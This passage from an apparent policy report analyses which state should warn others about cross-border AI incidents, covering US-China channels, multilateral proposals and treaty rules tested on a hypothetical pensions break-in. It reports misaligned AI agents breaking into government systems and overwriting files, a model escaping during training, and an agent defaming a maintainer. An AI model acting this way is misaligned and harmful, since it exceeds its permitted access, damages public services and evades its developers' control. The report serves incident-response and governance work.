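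| Google's case, with three victims | United States | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it publicly | Unknown | None known |

Of the three states, only the developer's is clear in every row, because all the companies are American. This is a practical argument for tying a notification duty to the company, since a foreign government that knows which model was involved at least knows which government to contact. But the sample is small and all the developers come from one country. The record might look very different for a Chinese developer, or for a customer running a published model on rented machines.

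The host state is unknown in all of these incidents. Companies have had little reason to publish it, and the press has shown little interest. A victim's government could perhaps identify it by tracing the traffic, as State C could in the pensions case, but it would first have to know that the traffic existed.

### Conduct, custom and undisclosed cases

These reports are good evidence of what companies and officials did and, in the Medicare case, of how long each step took. The Australian papers are especially useful because officials wrote them at the time, for each other, with no thought of setting a precedent. But because they come from only one side, they don't show what OpenAI's staff discussed between 12 August and 10 September, or whether any of them suggested calling the US government.

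The reports are poor evidence of a legal duty, because customary law depends on what states do and most of the conduct here was by companies. The faster notice OpenAI has promised could become standard in the industry without creating an obligation for any state. No government is known to have warned another, and the affected government whose reaction is best documented did not publicly claim that another government should have warned it. A lawyer for the United States could cite this as state practice against a duty. Australia's lawyer would reply that the Medicare case never tested the question, because a state can hardly breach a duty to pass on what it doesn't know.

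The sample is also skewed towards incidents that somebody chose to reveal or failed to hide. By 6 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its misaligned agents, and the table includes only a few of them. It is not known how many of the rest are outside the United States or how many are public bodies. OpenAI was still looking for others, using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. Its review goes back only to November 2025.

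## What governments have agreed or proposed on warning each other about AI incidents

Governments began to discuss how to warn each other about AI incidents while OpenAI was still searching its records for other break-ins. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, and other governments made wider but looser proposals that autumn. None of the texts specifies which state must give a warning, although some imply an answer.

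### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The proposal left out the dispute over chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

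Within a week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government announced the same for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text doesn't use the term, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference probably doesn't matter much, because the White House uses the term for AI in general. But if officials took it literally, a break-in at a pensions agency by an ordinary agent might not qualify.

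Neither announcement makes clear whose incidents the channel covers. Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the channel should let either nation promptly alert the other to "serious incidents involving its models". "Its" most naturally refers to the country sending the alert, so the United States would report on American models and China on Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also describes the channel as covering "each country's" models.

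On that reading, the duty to notify depends on the developer's state, but nobody has explained what makes a model American or Chinese. The company's place of incorporation would settle most cases, though not one in which an American firm has retrained and deployed a Chinese company's published model.

Having the developer's state give the warning is sensible for these two countries, partly because Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China. If a Chinese AI agent ran in Malaysia, a rule based on server location would make Malaysia responsible for the warning, even though Malaysia isn't part of the channel.

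It also suits the channel's purpose. Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Suppose an American company's agent accidentally gets into the network of a Chinese power company. The Chinese defenders trace it to the American company and suspect the US government. Washington is best placed to explain that a private company has lost control of its agent. In the pensions case, State C wanted a warning so that it could protect itself, but the US-China channel seems to be meant at least as much to protect the sender from retaliation.

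### When to call, who answers and what happens next

The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of "serious" ones. The Medicare breach, which involved a statistics portal, might not have fit either description.

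Who staffs the channel matters because an agency can only send alerts about incidents it knows of. In earlier talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This time the Treasury negotiated the channel. But whichever American agency runs it may have little to send, because California doesn't have to forward company reports to Washington. The Chinese government may not hear about a Chinese AI agent's break-in abroad either.

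In an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. LaRoche cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of how rivals can communicate.

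That history also shows that a hotline doesn't by itself create a duty to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they didn't agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The 1971 agreement also required the country whose weapon was involved to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless, wherever it was. Judging by what the two governments involved in the AI channel have published, that channel resembles the 1963 hotline more than the 1971 agreement.

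### After the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a vague term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation of AI, while Xi is asking for coordination between the two countries.

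The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the interview, doesn't mention the incident channel. In early December there was still no public sign that the channel was working.

The two governments do not trust each other much. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that the dispute over chips was still unresolved afterwards. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

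### What a channel for two countries can do

Distrust between the United States and China is also a reason for them to have a channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that some analysts considered the summit's modest steps important because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two covers the developer state for most of the strongest models without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree.

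An alert's usefulness depends on how much the sender is willing to reveal. If the United States told China which flaw an AI agent had used, Chinese hackers might use the same flaw to get into American systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That could be enough to identify an accident, though perhaps not to repair the damage.

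State C gets very little from the channel unless it is the United States or China. Bessent did not limit the channel to incidents that harm the country receiving the alert. The United States could therefore use it to tell China that an American agent had broken into an Australian portal, but the arrangement has no provision for telling Australia. The Early Notification Convention, by contrast, requires a warning to every state that an accident may physically affect.

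The channel also doesn't appear to oblige either government to send a warning. They agreed to set it up, but neither publicly promised to report particular incidents through it. Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that they planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but they announced no such document for AI incidents. Even a binding treaty between them would not normally give State C any rights.

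Its supporters expect other countries to benefit indirectly. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state news site, argues that the dialogue will help the whole world as well as the two countries. That is plausible if the dialogue prevents a conflict, but it wouldn't tell State C why its pensions had stopped. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough for global governance, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

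### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the same week, leaders and ministers of 21 countries outside the US-China channel, along with the European Commission, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the Dutch government published on 22 September. The signatories include Norway's prime minister, Finland's president and prime minister, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Australia. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

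The signatories want companies to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. According to Stanciuc's summary, they also want governments and regional bodies to "share reports of serious safety incidents". Under this proposal, whichever government has a report should share it, regardless of where the company is incorporated or where its servers are.

This would suit State C if the signatories had many reports to share, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which didn't sign. The European Commission is an exception because its AI Office receives reports on the most powerful models on the European market, including American ones. If the Commission followed the Call and made confidentiality agreements with countries such as Australia and Singapore, those countries could learn about incidents that California and Washington hadn't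 told them about. The Call is a non-binding political statement, so it doesn't require such agreements.

The leaders also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. A capability threshold wouldn't necessarily help with warnings. In the pensions case, State C needs to know about the break-in, but the agent might use a model that crossed the threshold months earlier.

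### Singapore's pilot and reports from users

At a virtual leaders' meeting held by Finland and Norway on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary trial as a more practical first step. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including near misses (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). His reason was that most information about frontier AI safety comes from the developers, who may not see what goes wrong when others use their models.

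Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one. They would then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to expand it. Joining would be voluntary, and any exchange would protect security and commercial secrets.

This brings the source of the information closer to the affected state. Participating governments might notice, without help from State A or State B, that their separate reports described the same agent. Reports would also cover near misses, so a government could tell the others about an intruder before any files were lost.

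However, the emphasis on users leaves out victims such as State C's pensions agency, which never used the agent that broke into it. The organisers would have to let victims report as well. Even then, the pilot would depend on somebody noticing the incident. In the Medicare case, the user was OpenAI itself, and the affected agency noticed nothing for almost three months, so the agency would have had no report to send during that time.

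A voluntary scheme is easier to start because governments can join without accepting legal liability or first settling which state must notify the others. It can also collect minor events that no law would require anyone to report. Wong cites aviation, where reviewing near misses has helped to improve safety. But aviation's voluntary schemes work alongside compulsory accident reporting, and states don't yet have to notify each other of AI accidents. A company or government that wants to hide an embarrassing incident could stay out of the pilot.

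Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Wong's pilot.

### Appeals in New York and Bridgetown

The most specific requests for a notification system at the UN came from people who don't represent governments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a high-level Security Council meeting on 23 September where four of them spoke.

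Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", which would probably exclude the pensions case. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid reporting and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. Altman spoke within a day of the Australian prime minister's complaint about the Medicare breach.

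Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did. Of the measures proposed, this would give State C the most information, because it could use the traces to find out how the agent got in and what it changed. But traces can also contain passwords, personal data and instructions for repeating the attack, so publishing them unedited could lead to new break-ins. Delangue's proposal would require action only from companies, not from their governments.

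Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His remarks were mainly about learning from incidents, which can wait for a careful report, whereas a warning may be needed within hours.

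The summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, but it does not require any state to send warnings about AI incidents. The investment could help some affected states indirectly, because a government needs trained staff to check a warning and act on it.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The common definition Bengio requested already partly exists. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, defined an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to harm such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The pensions break-in would therefore have been a hazard until the agent overwrote the files.

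In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an event, the harm and the AI system involved. Governments can model their own reporting schemes on it, but they don't have to, and those that do still have no duty to warn other governments. China and Singapore aren't OECD members.

The framework could still save time if State A and State C used the same form. State A's regulator could then forward a company's report without rewriting it, and State C's officials would know where in the report to look for the cause. But someone in State A would first have to decide to send it.

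### Reach and legal force

| Agreement or proposal | Who would give the warning | Would State C receive it? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | The developer state, on Bessent's description | Only if State C is the United States or China | No published duty to notify |
| Call for Control | Any government or regional body with a report | Possibly, if a signatory has a report and shares it | No |
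| Singapore's pilot | Users of AI, through participating countries | Possibly, if it joins and somebody notices the incident | No |
| Amodei's notification system | Not specified | Only for incidents significant to global security | No, an executive's proposal |
| Bridgetown statements | Not specified | No specific arrangement | No |
| OECD framework | Nobody, as it only standardises reports | Only if another government chooses to forward a report | No |

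Voluntary texts can make a treaty easier to agree, as they did for nuclear accidents. In January 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on which radioactive releases governments should report to each other and what the reports should contain. The guidelines weren't binding, and the Soviet Union gave no warning about Chernobyl the following year. But negotiators started from them, which helped governments agree on the Early Notification Convention soon after the accident.

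## Testing rules based on company, compute and territory

To turn the autumn 2026 proposals into a binding duty, negotiators would have to specify which government sends the warning. They could choose it by the location of the company, the computers or the harm. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, and it applies a simple rule based on each option to versions of the pensions case.

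- Company rule: the developer state must notify.
- Compute rule: the host state must notify.
- Territory rule: the affected state must notify.

The rules differ only in which state they name. The duty begins when any official body of that state learns of the incident, even if the agent has done no damage yet. The state must then notify every government the incident has harmed or may harm, and every government that could help stop or explain it. No other government has to notify anyone.

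### Seven versions of the pensions case

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend setting escalation points according to who can observe what, and when. The table does this for the pensions case. Some versions of the case include another country, State D.

| Version | Who probably knows first | Who can act | Company rule | Compute rule | Territory rule |
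|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model only on its own servers in State A | The company | A can halt the agent and obtain the logs | A notifies | A notifies | C notifies, and A has no duty |
| The developer rents servers in State B | The company | A can question the company; B can cut off the machines | A notifies | B must notify but knows nothing | C notifies, but knows only the damage |
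| Training runs in B, D and other countries, and the model breaks out during it | The company | A for the whole run; each host for its own site | A notifies | Several hosts must notify, most with nothing to report | C notifies, but knows only the damage |
| A subsidiary in State D builds and runs the model | The subsidiary | D directly; A through the parent company | D notifies, and A has no duty | The host notifies, if it knows | C notifies, and D has no duty |
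| A customer in State D runs the agent | The customer | D can question the customer; A can have the account suspended | A notifies from a partial record, and D has no duty | B must notify but knows nothing, and D has no duty | C notifies, and D has no duty |
| Unknown persons run downloaded weights | State C, if anyone | The host, once somebody finds the machines | A must notify but has nothing to report | Nobody can tell which state must notify | C notifies |
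| State A is hostile to State C | The company, then perhaps A | A, if it wants to; B can cut off the machines | A may stay silent or mislead | B must notify but knows nothing | C must tell A about its own weak point |

The company and compute rules assign the duty to notify to the same state only when the developer uses its own machines in its own country. If the developer rents machines abroad, the compute rule assigns the duty to the host country's government, which has no reason to suspect anything.

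The compute rule works less well when training is spread over several countries. Suppose one training run uses data centres in States B and D, which constantly exchange updates to the model. The model practises its tasks on machines in State D that have internet access, and breaks into State C's system from there. States B and D are both host states because both have computers that train the model, but only State D's machines contacted State C. A treaty could limit the duty to notify to the country whose machines sent the traffic, but that would exclude State B even if the model had been producing its instructions in State B.

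The company rule is weak because companies choose where to incorporate. A developer could put the subsidiary that builds its models in a country with a small ministry and no reporting law. A treaty could prevent this by placing the duty to notify on the state where the corporate group has its main seat, which is harder to move because executives and engineers work there. State A might then need State D's help to get documents from the subsidiary, though it could still pressure the parent company.

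None of the three rules works well when a customer runs the agent. The developer has only a partial record, and none of the rules places a duty on State D, which is best placed to get a full account from the customer. Aviation avoids this gap by giving the operator's state its own role.

The territory rule works best when the weights have been downloaded, because State C is then the only government with facts about the particular agent, and it can tell others what to look for. State A can say which model is probably involved and describe its known weaknesses, but only if State C asks.

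However, the territory rule could do harm if State A is hostile, because State C would have to tell an adversary about a vulnerability in its pensions system, possibly before fixing it.

If a treaty could contain only one of these rules, the company rule would be best. It works for the developer's own servers, rented servers and scattered training, and for subsidiaries if the treaty applies it to the whole corporate group. But it fails in the customer, downloaded-weights and hostile-state versions, which are too likely to ignore.

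### Any state that knows

A treaty could require whichever government first learns of an incident to notify, rather than assigning that duty to a particular state in advance. In the customer version, State D would have to notify once the customer told it about the incident. A country with no connection to the incident would also have to notify if its cyber agency had noticed the intrusion.

Drafters would do better to leave out the word "first". Governments seldom know what other governments have learned, so each could assume that another knew before it did. It is safer to require every state that knows to notify State C, and to lift that duty from a state once State C confirms that it already has the information.

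Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* comes close to proposing such a rule. The essay calls for a network of national AI safety institutes with binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. It also calls for agreements that require regulators to respond, as far as their own powers allow, once a counterpart in another country identifies a systemic harm. Whoever had the data would send it, wherever the company or its servers were.

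The essay's example gives this part of the proposal little support. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by the US company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them, some of whom were minors. Regulators on several continents responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carried it. These governments already knew about the harm but had little power over a company abroad, so they would have learned nothing new from a notification, though a duty to respond might have helped them. The proposed network would also leave out many possible victims, since it would initially link institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China.

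A more serious problem with any rule based on knowledge is that governments can deliberately avoid finding out. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a similar loophole in its own proposal, under which governments would notify their legislatures about offensive AI operations that could harm civilians. If the duty begins when the executive makes an internal finding, the executive can avoid the duty by not making one. The paper proposes tying the duty to the decision to authorise the operation instead.

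Nobody authorises an accident, so an incident treaty needs a different trigger for the duty to notify. Receipt of a company's report would work, because it has a date and the company can confirm sending the report. State A could then no longer say it was still deciding whether it knew about the incident.

This works only if companies report incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. If the company in State A had claimed that its agent couldn't find and exploit unknown software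 flaws, the agent's entry into the pensions system would be reportable even before it overwrote any files.

Ortega's trigger is better for State C than those in current American laws, but the scheme is domestic and would inform only the US government. It also focuses on publicly deployed models. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal used an unreleased model, so the scheme would not have covered it unless the government extended it to internal use, which Ortega considers possible in principle.

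Companies with a reporting duty may still be unsure what it covers. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, an online library of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the EU duty is uncertain.

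### Every connected state

A treaty could instead require every state with a defined link to the incident to give notice, whether the link is through the developer, the customer or the computers running the system. States would then not have to decide during an emergency whether territory matters more than incorporation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses similarly broad wording. It is a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, and Article I would require each party to prevent such development "within their borders and jurisdictions". State B's data centre is within its borders, and State A's company is plausibly within its jurisdiction. Article I covers prevention, not notification, but a notification article with the same scope would apply to both states.

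*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reads the right to life as covering threats from a state's territory as well as those subject to its jurisdiction, which supports including both in the rule when lives are at stake. The paper adds that the threat need not come from a human being, so State A couldn't avoid its duty by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But the paper applies this argument to the development of AI within a state, so it applies more clearly to the state where engineers do the work than to one where the company is merely registered.

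In the hostile version, State C would have a claim on both State A and State B. In the subsidiary version, neither the parent company's state nor the subsidiary's state could say that the duty to notify belonged to the other.

In ordinary cases the gain is smaller than it looks. A state can't warn of something it doesn't know about, so State B's duty would rarely begin before State C contacted it. When the servers are rented, State A would usually be the only state to give notice, as under the company rule. When several governments do know, each may leave it to the others to give notice.

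### One lead state, with others supplying the facts

To prevent this, a treaty could make one lead state responsible for the notice. This could be the home state of whoever ran the agent, so State A would lead when the developer ran it and State D when a customer did. The treaty could also require the other connected states to preserve their records and answer the lead state's questions within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

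Nuclear liability law uses a similar device for compensation, as Tran explains in a comparison of schemes that pay for cross-border harm. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, all claims after a reactor accident go to the reactor's operator, whether or not it was at fault. Victims don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part, and they generally claim in the country where the accident happened. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's insurance covers at least €700 million, a national layer adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million.

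A lead state would also let State C deal with just one office. But Tran doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. A reactor operator is a large company with a fixed site, whereas the company running an AI system may be a start-up in a poorer country that relies on someone else's model. Tran thinks it is close to infeasible to decide who in such a chain should be liable. Germany and Austria had already contested the idea of making only the operator liable while governments were drafting the Paris Convention. One objection was that other negligent companies would escape liability.

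These difficulties matter less for warnings than for compensation. A badly chosen lead state only has to send a message rather than find €700 million, and the other states still have to answer questions. Tran's paper is about compensation and deliberately proposes no particular institution, so it applies to warnings only by analogy.

Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna nuclear liability systems operated separately, and an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. AI agreements could leave the same gap. If State A had promised to warn only its partners in one agreement and State C belonged to another, State C would have no lead state.

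A lead state that fails to notify could be worse than no lead, because the other states might wait for it. The treaty would need to require any other state that knows to notify State C directly if the lead has not done so within a day. If State C has good reason to distrust the lead, the other states should notify State C at once. The table shows how the combined rules handle the versions that the company rule could not.

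| Version | Any state that knows | Every connected state | Lead state with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in State D runs the agent | D, once the customer tells it, and A if the developer notices | A, B and D, each once it knows | D leads; A and B supply records |
| Unknown persons run downloaded weights | C, or any government whose agencies notice | A, which may know nothing; nobody can identify the others | C leads until somebody traces the user; A answers questions about the model |
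| State A is hostile to State C | A on paper; in practice another state that knows | A on paper; in practice B, if it knows | A leads on paper; B or another state that knows steps in |

The lead-state rule is the most complete of the three, but also the hardest to negotiate. It depends on State C or someone else finding out who ran the agent, which may take days. Until then, the developer state is the sensible default, since investigators can often identify the model before they identify the customer.

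### Duplicate notices, secrets, blame and small host states

Several governments might send State C notices about the same break-in, and the notices might disagree. State A could report that the agent overwrote a few files, while State B's traffic records suggest that it also copied a database. A small cyber agency could lose hours comparing the two. But a second account is still useful because the first may be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the Medicare breach was about credentials. A shared case number would let officials attach later notices to the first.

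Somebody would have to decide what counts as one case. If copies of the same model make the same mistake in five countries, that could count as one incident or five. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of AI incident reporting. For an urgent warning, treating each victim as a separate case and linking the cases later is probably enough.

Secrecy is a harder problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* answers a similar objection by limiting the notice to confirmation that an internal review took place and a conclusion about proportionality, without the evidence. That may be enough for a legislature, but State C needs to know which system the agent entered, when, and whether the way in is still open. State A can supply this without revealing its intelligence sources.

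Sharing the flaw itself is riskier before the software's maker has fixed it. State A could advise State C to take the login page offline immediately, and send the technical details later through the maker.

Fear of admitting fault is another obstacle. The treaty could bar states from using a notice against each other, much as aviation keeps investigations separate from blame. The company might still be exposed, because pensioners could use the notice in a national court unless national law prevented it.

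Tran's comparison includes a stronger remedy, compensation without proof of fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO, UNICEF and the vaccine-sharing programme Covax set up schemes that compensated people for vaccine injuries on this basis. The schemes worked even in countries with weak courts, and manufacturers could supply vaccines quickly without first assessing their liability in each country. If a similar fund paid State C's pensioners, State A and the company would have less to lose by giving an early warning. But AI companies would have to pay into the fund to meet Tran's objection to covering private risks with public money.

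Some host states can't do what the rule requires. State B may be a small country with one huge foreign data centre and a few cyber officials. Even countries with some reporting rules may learn little about foreign tenants in their data centres. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a Brazilian judicial resolution and a Japanese procurement guideline that are already in operation, but both require only public bodies to report AI incidents, and only to another part of the same government.

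State B could reasonably accept a duty to keep a contact point open, order the cloud provider to preserve its records and forward them on request, but it shouldn't have to investigate a frontier model by itself. Luo's proposed rules for cloud providers would help ensure that these records exist. Companies might move their computing to countries with the lightest duties, but they would gain little if their home state still had to send the warning.

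### When an incident goes international

These rules don't specify who decides whether an incident is serious enough to tell other countries about. The 2026 stress test by Gomez, Harré and colleagues is about how to make that decision. A companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), sets out the eight criteria as a flowchart.

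The first two criteria are whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Under the third, three kinds of event lead straight to escalation without proof of harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. The fourth is whether there is a pattern of related incidents. The fifth is the severity of the harm, rated on a five-level scale whose top two levels lead to escalation. The remaining criteria are whether containing or responding to the incident's spread requires international coordination, whether irreversible harm has consequences abroad, and whether a near miss has revealed a danger to others.

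"Escalate" means the incident calls for international mobilisation, and "alert" means other countries should provide information or support. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian military intelligence influence campaign; propaganda planted for AI models to absorb in training |
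| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India, where AI's role was unknown; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities before a school shooting in Canada |

The outcomes depend partly on judgements that another team might make differently. For instance, the military case fell outside the scope of the test, although the criteria exclude no domains. With only ten cases, the test is more useful for finding faults in the criteria than for estimating how often they give the right answer.

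None of the outcomes identifies the government that must send the notice. The companion paper doesn't either, because Gomez and colleagues leave "defining institutional responsibilities" to others. They expect that, for now, incidents will probably be detected by developers or through public incident databases, neither of which is a government.

Some of the ten cases bear on which state should send the notice. The Russian campaign produced no signal in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered it. Under the company rule, the developer's state would have depended on a report that no developer could write. In the database case, the operator of the agent platform held the relevant data, which supports requiring the operator's state to notify as well as the developer's state.

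The Canadian case shows how much any rule depends on company reports. OpenAI had closed a user's account for violent activity but did not alert law enforcement, because the activity did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting. The company was American and the victims were in Canada, but a duty on the United States to notify Canada would have made no difference unless OpenAI had told American officials.

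The flowchart gives different answers for the pensions case at different times. While the agent is still active and could reach other countries, stopping it requires action in State B, so the incident escalates. Once the agent has finished, State C has restored its files and the payments have resumed, the flowchart discards the incident if the harm was moderate, because the harm has stopped spreading and nothing irreversible remains. The exception is an incident that also counts as a serious near miss.

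State C would still not know how the agent got in. Gomez and colleagues say that an "information gap", where the data needed to understand an incident are in several countries, is a reason for an alert, but the flowchart has no separate question about it. The flowchart does include a question about whether the affected country has enough capacity to respond, but no outcome depends on the answer. A notification treaty that borrowed the criteria should let a request from State C trigger at least an alert.

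The loss-of-control criterion, by contrast, is too broad when people run downloaded weights. It is met when the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down. Developers never have that ability over copies on other people's machines, so the criterion, read literally, would require escalating every incident involving a downloaded model, however trivial.

State C would also struggle with the first criterion if it had to apply the test alone, because it may not know that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues would keep such a case open while somebody looks for better evidence. In the pensions case, that evidence is in the company's logs, so State C would still need to find out which government could get them.
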